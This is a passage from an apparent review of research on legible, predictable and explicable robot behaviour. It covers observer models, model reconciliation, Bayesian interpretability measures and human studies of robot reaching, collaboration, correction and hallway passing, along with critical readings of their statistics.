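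A robot can also keep its plan and change the observer's model to fit it, by telling her something she doesn't know. Planning researchers call this model reconciliation. They treat a planning model as a list of separate statements, for example that a passage is open or that an action requires a free gripper. An explanation adds statements to the observer's list or removes them, and it succeeds if the robot's plan is the best one in her corrected model.

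In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (2019), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a robot searching a damaged building while a commander follows along on an old map. The commander expects the robot to use a passage that is now blocked. Its best route runs through two passages that opened up in the collapse, but the commander needs three corrections to the map to make sense of that route. The robot could instead clear some rubble and take a more familiar route, which is more work but needs only one correction. Every plan needs some explanation because the route the commander expects is blocked.

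Their planner, MEGA, weighs the two options by minimizing

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan to the robot

Here α multiplies the robot's extra cost, so it has the opposite effect to the α of Zhang and colleagues. When α is zero, the robot takes whichever plan needs the least explaining. If clearing the rubble adds 10 units of cost, the robot clears it as long as α is below 0.2. Above 0.2, it takes its best route and sends all three corrections. To find the candidates, MEGA starts from the commander's model and changes one statement at a time to match the robot's. It computes the best plan in each model and stops when it reaches a model whose best plan is also the best for the robot.

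Adapting and explaining can be compared on one scale. Take again the robot whose elbow would hit a shelf if its hand went straight for the green bottle. In plan A, the robot moves the red bottle aside and comes in from the left. This takes 10 units of effort and lies at a distance of 6 from what the woman at the table expects. In plan B, it first drives around the table to a spot where its arm has room to reach almost straight. This takes 14 units of effort but lies at a distance of only 1. The robot can also tell her about its elbow and then carry out plan A. The explanation takes 2 units of effort and makes A the plan she expects, which reduces its distance to 0. If w is the weight on distance, the totals are 10 + 6w for A without the explanation, 14 + w for B, and 12 for A with the explanation.

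| Weight w | A, silent | B, silent | A, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 14.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 22 | 16 | 12 |

A robot that can't explain itself switches from plan A to plan B, the explicable plan, when w passes 0.8. If it can explain itself, explaining A beats doing A silently once w is above 1/3, and it beats B at every weight, because B has a penalty of 14 before the distance is counted. The robot would choose B only if explaining carried a higher penalty. With a penalty of 6 for explaining, B is the best choice for any w between 0.8 and 2. That could happen if the robot has a poor radio link or the listener is too busy to take in an explanation.

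All this assumes that the robot knows the observer's model and that the observer believes whatever the robot tells her, true or not. MEGA also measures how hard an explanation is to follow by counting its corrections, which is crude because one surprising fact can be harder to absorb than three unsurprising ones.

Some recent systems use simpler observer models to decide when to speak. For each action, the robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. For example, the list for opening a door includes going through it. The robot explains itself when its next action isn't on the list. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with robots that a user guides one action at a time. The robot's models of objects and actions use symbols that correspond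 to English words, so it can refer to a green mug where another system might have no name for the object.

### An observer who may think of something else

The observer in these methods has one model of the robot and knows its goal. In work on legible motion, she considers several goals but assumes that one of them is right. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2021), Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues drop both restrictions. Their observer starts with a set of models the robot might be using, each with its own goal, actions and costs, and assigns each a prior probability. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she watches.

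One member of the set, M0, stands for the possibility that all her other models are wrong. It describes an agent that acts at random and gives every possible behavior the same small probability. It has a lower prior than the other models. If the robot does something very unlikely under all the others, M0 becomes the best explanation.

In this framework, the explicability of a behavior is the total probability the observer gives to all models except M0. It is high when she thinks she can explain what she sees, even if she hasn't settled on one explanation. Legibility is the total probability she gives to the models, again excluding M0, that have the right value for some feature the robot should convey, usually its goal. Predictability, as planning researchers use the term, is the probability she gives to the steps the robot will actually take next.

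The older definitions follow from extra assumptions. If the observer has only one model besides M0 and judges only the finished plan, explicability depends on how much more the plan costs than the best plan in her model. The version of legibility that Sreedharan and colleagues find in earlier work, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, requires that the models differ only in their goals and that M0 has a prior of zero. The older version of predictability requires that the observer has only one model, that this model is correct, and that M0 again has a prior of zero.

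Setting M0 to zero has consequences that appeared in earlier work on legibility. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that is delivering coffee, while its manager thinks it could be delivering either coffee or mail. A route that suits both errands equally well is explicable but not legible, and one that suits only coffee is both. The robot could also take an enormous detour that makes little sense for coffee and even less for mail. If the manager considers only these two errands, the detour is strong evidence for coffee. If the manager can also think "I have no idea what it's doing", most of the probability goes to that possibility. In this framework, inexplicable behavior is therefore also illegible.

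The same addition stops the runaway exaggeration in the two-bottle scene. Effort wasted on a wide swing cancels out between the two bottles, but not between a bottle and M0, which finds a wild path no less likely than a straight one. Suppose a perfectly efficient path to a bottle gives that bottle a weight of 1, and M0 always has a weight of 0.02. The probabilities at the halfway point become:

| Halfway point | Green, without M0 | Green, with M0 | M0 |
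|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 5) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| (2, 5) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| (3, 5) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| (6, 5) | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| (20, 5) | 0.87 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of green now peaks just beyond (3, 5) and then drops sharply, so the robot has no reason to swing out any farther. M0 serves the same purpose as the trust region, but it is part of the observer model instead of a limit imposed from outside. Someone still has to choose its weight, though. With a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the peak would move out to about (4.5, 5), and only tests with people could show which value is more accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues had run only preliminary studies when they published the framework.

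Explicability therefore also depends on what else the robot could have done. If the observer learns that the room has a motorized shutter, she finds every slower way of darkening it harder to explain, even though the robot's plan hasn't changed and is no farther from the one she first expected.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe interaction between people and robots as an open-world problem. An observer may already have ideas about the robot that its designer never listed, and strange behavior may give her new ones. M0 can represent the fact that she has started looking for another explanation, but not which one she will find. For example, after a third strange detour she may decide that the robot's camera is faulty and stop being surprised by detours. The framework covers single encounters and cannot add this theory to her set of models.

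M0 also gains probability only when a behavior fits nothing on the list well. If an agent's unlisted goal calls for the same actions as a listed one, the observer has no reason to suspect the unlisted goal.

### When the observer sees only part of the behavior

All these methods give the observer a full view of the robot. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), by Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, deals with an observer who sees only some of what happens. The agent knows which of its movements the observer can see, so it can compute what the observer believes at each step and plan its next moves accordingly. The observer is simulated and expects the agent to take an efficient route with an occasional mistake.

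One of the researchers' mazes has three possible goals, and the agent is visible in only one row of cells. When they rewarded the agent for legibility and its goal was on the left, it went to the leftmost visible cell and returned there several times before going on. Each appearance made the observer more certain of the left goal. When they rewarded it for explicability, measured with a random-behavior hypothesis like M0, the agent went directly to a visible cell that lay on a sensible route to all three goals. This quickly convinced the observer that the agent wasn't moving at random, but gave her hardly any information about where it was going.

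A further test shows that an observer can predict an agent's actions correctly while holding a false belief about it. Lepers and colleagues rewarded the agent for making its next action easy to guess, and at first they didn't penalize it for moving. The agent went to a hidden part of the maze and chose "down" forever. The observer kept guessing "down" correctly but thought the agent was in a different cell, and the agent never reached its goal. Adding a small penalty for each move solved the problem.

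When several observers watch from different places, each may see only part of the robot's path. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) score the path's legibility separately for each observer, using only the stretch that observer can see, and add up the scores. Early moments in each stretch carry more weight, so an observer who first sees the robot halfway along still gets a clear signal soon after it comes into view. The score no longer changes smoothly as the path shifts, so the planner can't use gradient ascent and instead improves the path by trying random variations.

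An agent that plans for an observer needs to represent what she thinks. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) do this with a copy of the agent's own model. The copy has the same variables and connections, but its probabilities can differ, for instance because the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. The agent can measure how much the two models differ and reduce the gap by acting differently or saying something. In a user study, people guessed a robot's intention much sooner when it announced its most informative actions first than when it announced its actions in the order of the plan. The most informative actions were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal.

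They also applied the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning to cross a tunnel while walking on cells of one color. The more strongly an action pointed to the agent's own color over the others, the more the agent favored it. With a moderate weight on this preference, legibility rose from 0.30 to 0.48, while the share of crossings completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 95%. With five times that weight, legibility rose only to 0.51, and the success rate fell to 87%.

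*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes something similar for language models, which would track what a user knows and misunderstands to help the user understand the models. In a conversation, the user can bring up an idea that the language model hadn't accounted for. The mirror model doesn't allow this, because it builds the observer out of the agent's own variables, and she can't suspect anything that those variables don't describe.

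## Experiments in which people judge recorded robot behavior

Nearly every observer described so far has been a formula. The cheapest way to check such a formula against people is to film a robot, show them the clip and ask what the robot is about to do. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Later experimenters have borrowed from their design and disputed its results.

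### The same reach in two versions

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether the predictable way of doing a task and the legible way differ for real viewers as well as in the formulas. They hypothesized only that two such movements exist for some task, so one well-chosen scene was enough. Two objects stood close together, and the target was always the one on the right. Three characters reached for it: a simulated dot (the "point robot"), the two-armed robot HERB, and a human. Each reached once along a path that the formulas rate as more predictable and once along a path they rate as more legible.

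Video let the researchers hold almost everything else constant. HERB moved its elbow and fingers the same way in both clips, with the same timing. The researchers cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes, and slowed the clips down so that viewers' reaction speed would matter less. The formulas gave HERB's two reaches fairly similar scores, 0.54 and 0.42 for predictability, and 0.63 and 0.67 for legibility.

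Different people judged predictability and legibility. Those who judged predictability saw the character in its starting position, imagined how it would reach the goal, and drew that path. Then they watched the clips and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched the path. Those who judged legibility watched a single clip and stopped it as soon as they knew what the character was reaching for. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Someone who stopped the clip at a random moment and guessed would average 2.5, which implies a maximum score of 10.

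The legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73. If the score falls evenly with time and both groups were equally accurate, a difference of one point means that people recognized the goal about a tenth of a clip sooner. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the choice of path accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. The rest comes mostly from differences between viewers. People also rated the predictable reach 0.8 points closer to what they had imagined, and the choice of path explains a similarly small share of the variation in those ratings.

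Scoring every wrong answer as zero is a bit harsh, since it assumes that a viewer who guessed wrong early would have stayed wrong until the hand touched the bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa also estimated how likely viewers were to be right at each moment, assuming that everyone starts at 50% and ends at 100%. The legible reach was ahead throughout on this estimate too. Its advantage was clear for the point robot and for HERB but weaker for the human. Viewers of the human's exaggerated reach usually named the right object, but they took longer to answer. The researchers suspect that people know human movement so well that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate. If so, a humanlike robot should exaggerate less than other robots.

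The straight path, which was supposed to be predictable, matched people's expectations better than the legible path for the point robot and, apparently, for the human. For HERB, the legible path matched at least as well, because some people drew a straight line and others drew something like the legible path. The published p-value for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant, but Dragan and Srinivasa count the result as support, so 0.28 is probably a misprint for 0.028.

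The researchers then asked the five people mentioned earlier to describe and explain the reach they expected. Two expected HERB to reach from the right because of the other bottle. One of them thought its hand was so big that it would knock that bottle over, and the other thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, along two straight segments that met at a point on the right. So three of the five expected a detour to the right, roughly what the legibility optimizer had produced for a different reason. HERB's legible reach may have worked partly because viewers expected HERB to move that way. If so, it is weaker evidence for the theory than the point robot's reach, where viewers expected a straight line and the swing still helped.

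### How much exaggeration helps

The trust region, which caps the cost of a legible path at a limit β, rests on the prediction that more exaggeration will make the goal clearer to people up to some point and confuse them beyond it. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with the point robot and seven levels of exaggeration. The lowest was the predictable path, and for the other six they doubled β from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people, each of whom saw one path, and kept 297 usable answers, or about 42 per level. The scoring was the same as before, and the clips ran for 28 seconds.

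Legibility rose quickly with β and then leveled off. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path, and average legibility peaked at a β of 40. The level of exaggeration accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times the share in the larger study. The difference isn't too surprising, because this experiment covered a much wider range of paths and used only the character whose expected motion the model got right.

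The predicted decline did not appear, as the score at β = 320 was not significantly below its peak. A further test, borderline at p = 0.05, indicated that any drop was smaller than 2.81 points, but a drop within that limit could still be considerable. Dragan and Srinivasa saw from the distribution of individual scores that people who watched the most extreme path tended either to stop the clip almost at once or to wait until the very end. The opening swing to the right let many of them answer immediately. The middle of the path seemed not to help those who hesitated, but the score can't show this directly because it depends on when people choose to stop.

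In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers chose when participants answered. Each person saw the first half of one of three paths (the predictable one, β = 40 or β = 320), then named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and said how strongly they believed that the robot was heading for neither object. Confidence, with wrong answers counted as negative, was highest for β = 40 and significantly lower for β = 320. (The published p-value is 0.45, apparently another misprint, since the test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.) People who saw the β = 320 path also believed far more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object, a much sharper difference than the one in confidence (t = 5.7 against 2.4).

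The model that produced the path does not account for this suspicion. The main experiment could not measure it either, because it recorded only the time and the choice of object. Someone who thought the extreme path was a malfunction, but still considered the right-hand object the better guess, would have raised the legibility score. The question about "neither" may have suggested the idea to some people, but everyone in the follow-up answered it, so it does not explain the difference between the paths.

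### When exaggeration makes guessing harder

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, first studied how people reach when they want to be understood. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles five centimeters apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table pretended to work on his laptop. In the other, he watched, and the participants had to make their target clear by movement alone.

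When people were trying to communicate, they moved more slowly, taking about 750 milliseconds instead of 650. Without noticing, they also opened their hand to its widest earlier, after 59% of the movement instead of 71%. In 103 of 224 comparisons they changed their grasp, often taking the nearer bottle from the front or side and the farther one from the top or the opposite side. They rarely swung wide. Only some people deviated noticeably, by around 15 centimeters, and only in layouts where one bottle was partly in the way of the other. The pilot had been misleading on this point because two of its five participants already knew the work, and their movements closely resembled Dragan's legible paths.

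The researchers then gave a simulated robot arm all 16 combinations of four cues: a slower reach, an earlier hand opening, a changed grasp and an exaggerated path. With three layouts and two possible targets, that made 96 videos. Thirty people watched all of them and stopped each one when they were sure of the target, with a gift card as an incentive to be fast and accurate. The score for a correct guess was the fraction of the video that had played, and the score for a wrong guess was 1, so lower scores are better.

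| Other cues present | Path and grasp unchanged | Exaggerated path | Changed grasp | Exaggerated path and changed grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.629 | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Earlier hand opening | 0.515 | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.485 |
| Slower reach | 0.504 | 0.602 | 0.460 | 0.471 |
| Both | 0.515 | 0.593 | 0.458 | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone gave the worst score, 0.629, compared with 0.533 for a reach with no cues. Combining all four cues gave the best, 0.444. When the grasp stayed the same, exaggeration worsened the score by 0.08 to 0.10, whichever other cues the robot used. When the grasp changed, exaggeration improved the score slightly in three of the four cases and worsened it slightly in the other. Testing exaggeration alone would not have shown that its effect depended on the grasp.

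The score favors slow movements because it measures time as a share of the video. If slowing the robot made a video 15% longer, as it did with people's own reaches, a score of 0.504 would mean a later guess in seconds than 0.533 in the shorter video. The combination of all four cues would still do better, but only slightly. The analysis also seems to treat the 2,880 answers as independent, although they came from 30 people, so the averages are more trustworthy than the p-values.

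Kebüde and colleagues think exaggeration failed partly because of the videos. Viewers saw the robot from one fixed position, on a screen that conveys depth poorly. The robot also exaggerated in only one way, horizontally away from the other object. In two of the three layouts, one object stood wholly or partly in front of the other, so a viewer across the table would have had to judge depth to get much information from the exaggeration. This explanation fits the viewpoint experiments by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which people guessed better when the exaggeration was planned for their viewing angle.

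Another difference is that the researchers took the timings and main points of this robot's path from one participant's movements in their own experiment, rather than using an observer model to determine how far the robot should swing. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against exaggeration as a general technique than against a path that an optimizer has fitted to the scene.

The experimenters also told participants beforehand that the robot would not try to mislead them. This is reasonable for testing how well honest cues work, but an observer would normally have to decide whether a movement that seems to point to one object is a reason to believe that object is the robot's goal.

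Poor depth on a screen can't be the only problem, because exaggeration has also ranked second when people watched a robot in person. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people, one at a time, across a table from Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Between them was a row of cups, ten of which were possible targets. Each participant watched 150 eight-second reaches, keeping a pointer aimed at the cup they thought the robot was reaching for, so the researchers could record when they settled on the right one.

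People settled on a guess about the hand's target soonest when the hand moved in a straight line while pointing at it. Of the five kinds of motion, an exaggerated curve with the same pointing was next best. People were consistently faster with the straight path than with the curve, but the difference was not significant in the pairwise comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that exaggeration brought no benefit. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the crowded table. With two bottles, a hand can swing away from the wrong one into empty space, but in a row of cups it usually swings toward another cup.

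The direction of the hand mattered more. When the robot followed the same straight line with its hand pointing down at the table, people took significantly longer to settle on the right cup. The motion with the smallest change in joint angles was the most efficient for the robot, but it did not look efficient to the observers and was the hardest to read early on. People got better at reading it with practice, though not as good as they were with the other motions.

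In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) ran a series of experiments with people to compare several published methods for generating readable arm motion. Which method did better depended partly on the design of the robot arm and the measure of success. According to Kebüde and colleagues' summary of the experiments, simple and straight motions could express the goal as well as Dragan's legible motion, depending on how humanlike the robot was. A legibility score computed only from the hand's path, as in the bottle scene, does not account for how the rest of the robot looks.

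### Ratings of explicable plans

In tests of explicable plans, by contrast, viewers know the robot's goal and judge whether its way of reaching that goal makes sense.

Zhang and colleagues tested their tower-building robot with 13 people on a university campus. For each of eight towers, three to five blocks high, the participants watched one video of the robot following the least-effort plan and one of it following the explicable plan. They marked each action that they could connect with building the tower, then rated the whole plan from 1 to 10 for how comprehensible it was. They marked 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% in the explicable ones. The overall ratings were 6.92 and 9.65, respectively. The two measures agreed reasonably well, which gives some support to counting purposeful actions as a measure of how comprehensible people find a plan.

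These differences are large, but the researchers had chosen problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look strange. The least-effort plan was less explicable than the most explicable plan in only four of the 23 training problems, so the average gain over ordinary tasks would presumably be much smaller. Labels on the heavy blocks might also have made the least-effort plans look sensible, but the experiment did not test this.

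Kulkarni and colleagues had ten people judge plans for the simulated car in 13 new traffic problems. The participants marked each of the car's actions as explicable or not. In all 13 problems, they marked a larger share of actions as explicable, on average, in the explicable plan than in the cost-optimal plan. For the delivery robot, nine people judged plans for eight problems from pictures of the intermediate steps, and again preferred the explicable plans. They gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on electronic devices.

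The planner had learned to predict this kind of mark from earlier viewers who labeled actions in the same way. The ratings therefore show that what it learned carried over to new problems and new viewers. They don't show whether a driver behind the car would brake sooner, or whether someone waiting for a coffee would rather have the robot make two trips. The experimenters also told viewers the robot's goal, so a viewer who found every step sensible had not tested whether the robot had that goal.

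### Letting people answer "something else"

The observer model with the catch-all hypothesis M0, "none of the explanations I have thought of", makes predictions that the older definitions don't. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested three of them in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, using pictures of an office robot's route across a grid on Mechanical Turk.

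One prediction is that a detour looks stranger when the robot had more reasonable alternatives. The researchers showed 34 people two nearly identical maps side by side, with the same detour on both. One map allowed more routes close to the straight one. The researchers excluded the 12 people who had not described a straight line as the expected route. On a scale from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), the remaining 22 gave the detour an average rating of 8.23 on the map with more alternatives and 7.59 on the other (p = 0.04). This is only weak support, because the difference is small and a third of the answers were excluded.

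Another prediction is that behavior is no more surprising when it fits two possible goals than when it fits one. One group saw a route that could lead to either the coffee or the mail, and the 32 people who passed the check question rated their surprise at 2.2 out of 7 on average. The other group saw a route that could lead only to the coffee, and the 31 who passed averaged 1.9. The difference is not significant (p = 0.4), which Sreedharan and colleagues take as agreement with the framework. But groups of this size would reliably reveal only a rather large difference, about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

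The remaining test gave by far the clearest result. The robot could not turn back, so once it had gone far enough to the right, it could no longer reach the mail. Under a legibility formula that includes only coffee and mail as possible goals, this makes it almost certain that the robot was going for the coffee. Participants were told that the robot might have other tasks, and the map also showed an unexplained plant and trash bin. Of the 30 people who saw the long detour, 27 said that the robot was going for neither the coffee nor the mail. Of the 31 who saw a sensible route to the coffee, 28 named the coffee.

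So the most legible route under the old definition misled nine people in ten about the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar but weaker effect with the extreme path of the point robot. It is less clear what the 27 people were thinking. The researchers had placed one of the unexplained objects in the direction of each possible route, so some people may have reasonably concluded that the robot was going to the bin or the plant. Others may have had no idea what it was doing. M0 describes the second reaction better than the first, and "neither" covers both. No group saw the detour without the hint about other tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have thought of another goal unprompted.

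A correct multiple-choice answer can be a guess rather than an inference. In the simulation of shared control by Liu and colleagues, 54% of answers were correct with ordinary assistance, about what guessing between two targets would give. In just 38% of those trials, participants had the impression halfway through that the robot had understood them.

More recent experimenters have asked a wider range of questions. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), each participant watched ten of 78 clips of a robot moving around people, most of them about ten seconds long, and predicted what the robot would do next. The possible answers included letting the pedestrian go ahead and "Other". Participants also answered separate questions about how confident they were and how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people. It makes sense to separate confidence from trust, because someone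 can be quite sure that a robot is about to turn left and still not want to stand near it.

### What a clip leaves out

With recordings, hundreds of people can judge exactly the same movement, and an experimenter can change the path of a robot's hand while keeping its speed and grasp the same. The trust-region study would have been a lot of work with a live robot and one participant at a time.

People who judge recorded robot behavior have no task of their own, face no consequences for guessing wrong, and have plenty of time. A person reaching for a bottle in Kebüde's experiment took about two-thirds of a second. The clips in the trust-region study lasted 28 seconds, so a viewer who stopped one a tenth of the way through had already watched for almost three seconds. Slow clips show which part of a path indicates the robot's goal, but they don't show whether people would notice it at working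 speed while busy with a task.

A clip also shows only the movement. In all the reaching experiments, the researchers chose the target and then made the path to it, so they always knew the right answer. Legibility can still be measured this way.

A robot's goal can differ from the one its supervisor wants, though. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes a shape-sorting experiment in which the two often differed. Sixty people each supervised 64 trials. In the low-competency conditions, the robot planned to put the shape in the correct hole only 25% of the time. Its motion was predictable, legible or illegible, depending on the group. In the illegible condition, it first moved toward holes it did not plan to visit. In this setup, legible motion makes an upcoming mistake as clear as an upcoming correct placement, which gives the supervisor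 a chance to step in.

That works because the planned path leads to the planned hole, even when that hole is the wrong one. But if the green bottle was on the right, a supervisor watching a clip of the hand that had learned to grasp whichever bottle is on the right would see no sign of the mistake.

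## Experiments in which people work beside or walk past the robot

Unlike someone watching a clip, a person who shares a task with a robot has her own work to do, so guessing the robot's goal early is useful only if it helps her get that work done. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether it helps in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, where people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot.

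### Making tea with a robot

The robot fetched a colored cup, and the participant collected the matching ingredients from color-coded bins. She couldn't start until she knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they only had to guess on the first and third orders. The third was harder to guess because the back cups were farther from the robot and closer together than the front cups.

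Eighteen people did the round three times, once with each of three "programs", as the experimenters called them. One program moved the hand predictably, taking an efficient path to the cup. Another used the legibility formula to make the target clear early. The third was purely functional and tried random movements until it had pieced together a path that reached the cup without a collision. Because this kind of planner finds a different path every time, the researchers generated several and kept the one with the lowest legibility score. The results therefore show how much harm functional motion can do, which may be more than it usually does. All the movements took the same amount of time.

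The main measure was coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the participant either named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the formula implies.

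Total task time, measured until the last ingredient was on the tray, was also shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In the video recordings, some people who had identified the cup early looked back at the robot while collecting the ingredients to check that they were right, which lost them some of the time they had gained. The earlier experiments with clips could not have shown this because viewers had nothing left to do after answering.

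The p-value of 0.27 may understate the benefit, though. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, and chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than 1% of the time. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis appears to have treated the 54 test orders as coming from 54 different people, which would hide a small but consistent gain. Legible motion probably saved some time overall, but less than the 33% might suggest.

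Twelve participants liked the legible program best, but they felt no safer with it than with the predictable one. Contrary to expectation, most people worked alongside the erratic functional motion instead of waiting for it to end before starting their own part. It bothered them that the motion was hard to coordinate with, and one called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. People may trust a robot more in a laboratory than they would elsewhere.

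### Why people's own accounts can mislead

Participants also rated how legible each program's motion was and how well it matched what they would have expected, given the target cup. They tended to rate the legible motion higher on both, although in theory the predictable motion should have scored higher on the second. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Some participants described the predictable motion as "inefficient" or wrongly said that it started toward the other cup. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that people found one motion easier to work with and concluded that it was the one they would have expected.

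To check this, the researchers showed videos of the two motions to 16 people online who did not have to infer the robot's goal. These viewers first imagined how the robot would reach for the cup, then chose the video closer to what they had imagined. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time.

Both figures need some caution. The correlation of 0.91 combines all three programs, and people rated the functional motion low on both scales, which would produce a high correlation even if they had rated the other two differently. The online result has a p-value of 0.025, which matches 22 out of 32 choices, so each of the 16 viewers probably chose twice. The viewers also watched a screen instead of sitting beside the robot, so the missing task wasn't the only difference. Still, the tea makers rated the legible motion at least as high as the predictable motion, even though they had done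 a practice round in which the robot moved predictably, which should have led them to expect that motion.

Participants also read intentions into the functional motion. They said the robot "appeared to be searching before selecting a cup", that it had "its own agenda", or that it "tricked me". One participant preferred this program to the others, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three. The planner had no model of an observer, so it could not have been trying to trick anyone. But the researchers had picked its least legible path, so participants who felt misled were right that the motion was misleading, though this was due to the researchers' choice rather than any intention of the robot's.

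If you ask people after a shared task whether they understood the robot, their answers will partly reflect how smoothly the task went. It is safer to ask them for a prediction before the robot finishes, or to record when they act on one. People's confidence can also understate how well they understand the robot. In the video study *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, expressive body motion raised correct predictions from about 14% to 44%, while average confidence fell from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. Two robots that moved identically would also get the same ratings even if they had different goals.

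### Steering an arm and correcting one

Under shared control, the robot guesses the person's goal. Legible motion shows her that guess, and she can check it as soon as she can read it from the motion.

Liu and colleagues tested legible assistance on a real robot arm with 15 people, who used a game controller to steer it toward one of two small boxes eight centimeters apart. Each person made five reaches with ordinary assistance and five with legible assistance, under the same rules for dividing control between person and robot. Joystick effort was 27% lower with legible assistance, but the reaches took longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). If the researchers averaged the effort over each reach, as they did in their simulation, the total effort per reach fell by only about 18%.

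Unlike in the simulation, Liu and colleagues didn't pause the real arm to ask people which target it had inferred, because stopping it midway could have been unsafe. The evidence that people understood the real arm comes from their effort and ratings. The drop in effort is fairly convincing, since people would presumably ease off only if they were content with where the arm was going. Ratings rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10 for how intuitive the robot was, and from 5.3 to 8.2 for the collaboration. The two ratings correlated at 0.93, and they conclude that the feeling of being understood is the main driver of good collaboration. The tea study suggests the simpler explanation that people who find a task easy rate everything about it more highly.

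Seeing the robot's guess early should be most useful when the guess is wrong, but Liu and colleagues did not test that case. The closest evidence comes from the shape-sorting experiment in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, where supervisors could take hold of the arm and redirect it when it was heading for the wrong place. To motivate them, the experimenters falsely told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more for each success. In fact, everyone received the full payment.

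The researchers expected legible motion to make people correct the robot earlier and judge better when a correction was necessary. They found no evidence of either. The robot's track record mattered much more:

| | Robot that planned correctly 25% of the time | Robot that planned correctly 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that supervisors failed to correct | 11% | 3% |
| Correct placements that supervisors "corrected" anyway | 2% | 10% |

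The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they assumed that people would trust a reliable robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard than an incompetent one, which they give the benefit of the doubt.

Supervisors also stepped in very late, so they mostly didn't act on whatever they could have learned from the early part of a legible path. When they corrected the unreliable robot, an average of 4% of its planned path was left with legible motion and 5% with predictable motion. For the reliable robot, the figures were 16% and 14%.

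With only ten people in each of the six conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The supervisors may also have lost little by waiting, because a shape that is nearly at the wrong hole is still easy to redirect. Legible motion could also hardly have revealed half of the mistakes, in which the robot was going to miss the holes and put the shape down on the bench near the correct hole. From a distance, a path to that spot looks much like a path to the hole, so motion that clearly distinguishes the four holes would have suggested that the robot was heading for the correct one.

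### Passing a robot in a hallway

People who meet a robot in a hallway want to know which side it will pass them on and rarely care where it will end up. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared robots that signal their passing side with robots that signal their destination. They used room dividers to build a hallway two meters wide and just under six meters long, and asked 45 people to walk back and forth in it, putting colored stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always traveled the other way, so the two met head-on. Each person made six crossings with each of five controllers.

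All five controllers shared the same planner. Twenty times a second, it sampled 250 possible movements for the next three seconds and scored them for progress and safety. Four of the controllers also rewarded movements that made the robot's intention clear, but each used a different definition of that intention.

The destination controller signaled which end of the hallway the robot was heading for. The fixed-side controller signaled that the robot would pass on the left or on the right, a side that was assigned at random and kept for the whole encounter. The adaptive-side controller tracked the person's movement and chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, switching if necessary. The last controller, social momentum, modeled the person and the robot as a pair turning around each other. It rewarded movements that strengthened whichever direction of turning was already emerging,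 so it also adapted to the person.

| Controller | Rated competence (1–9) | Rated discomfort (1–9) | Time between a settled passing and the closest point | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
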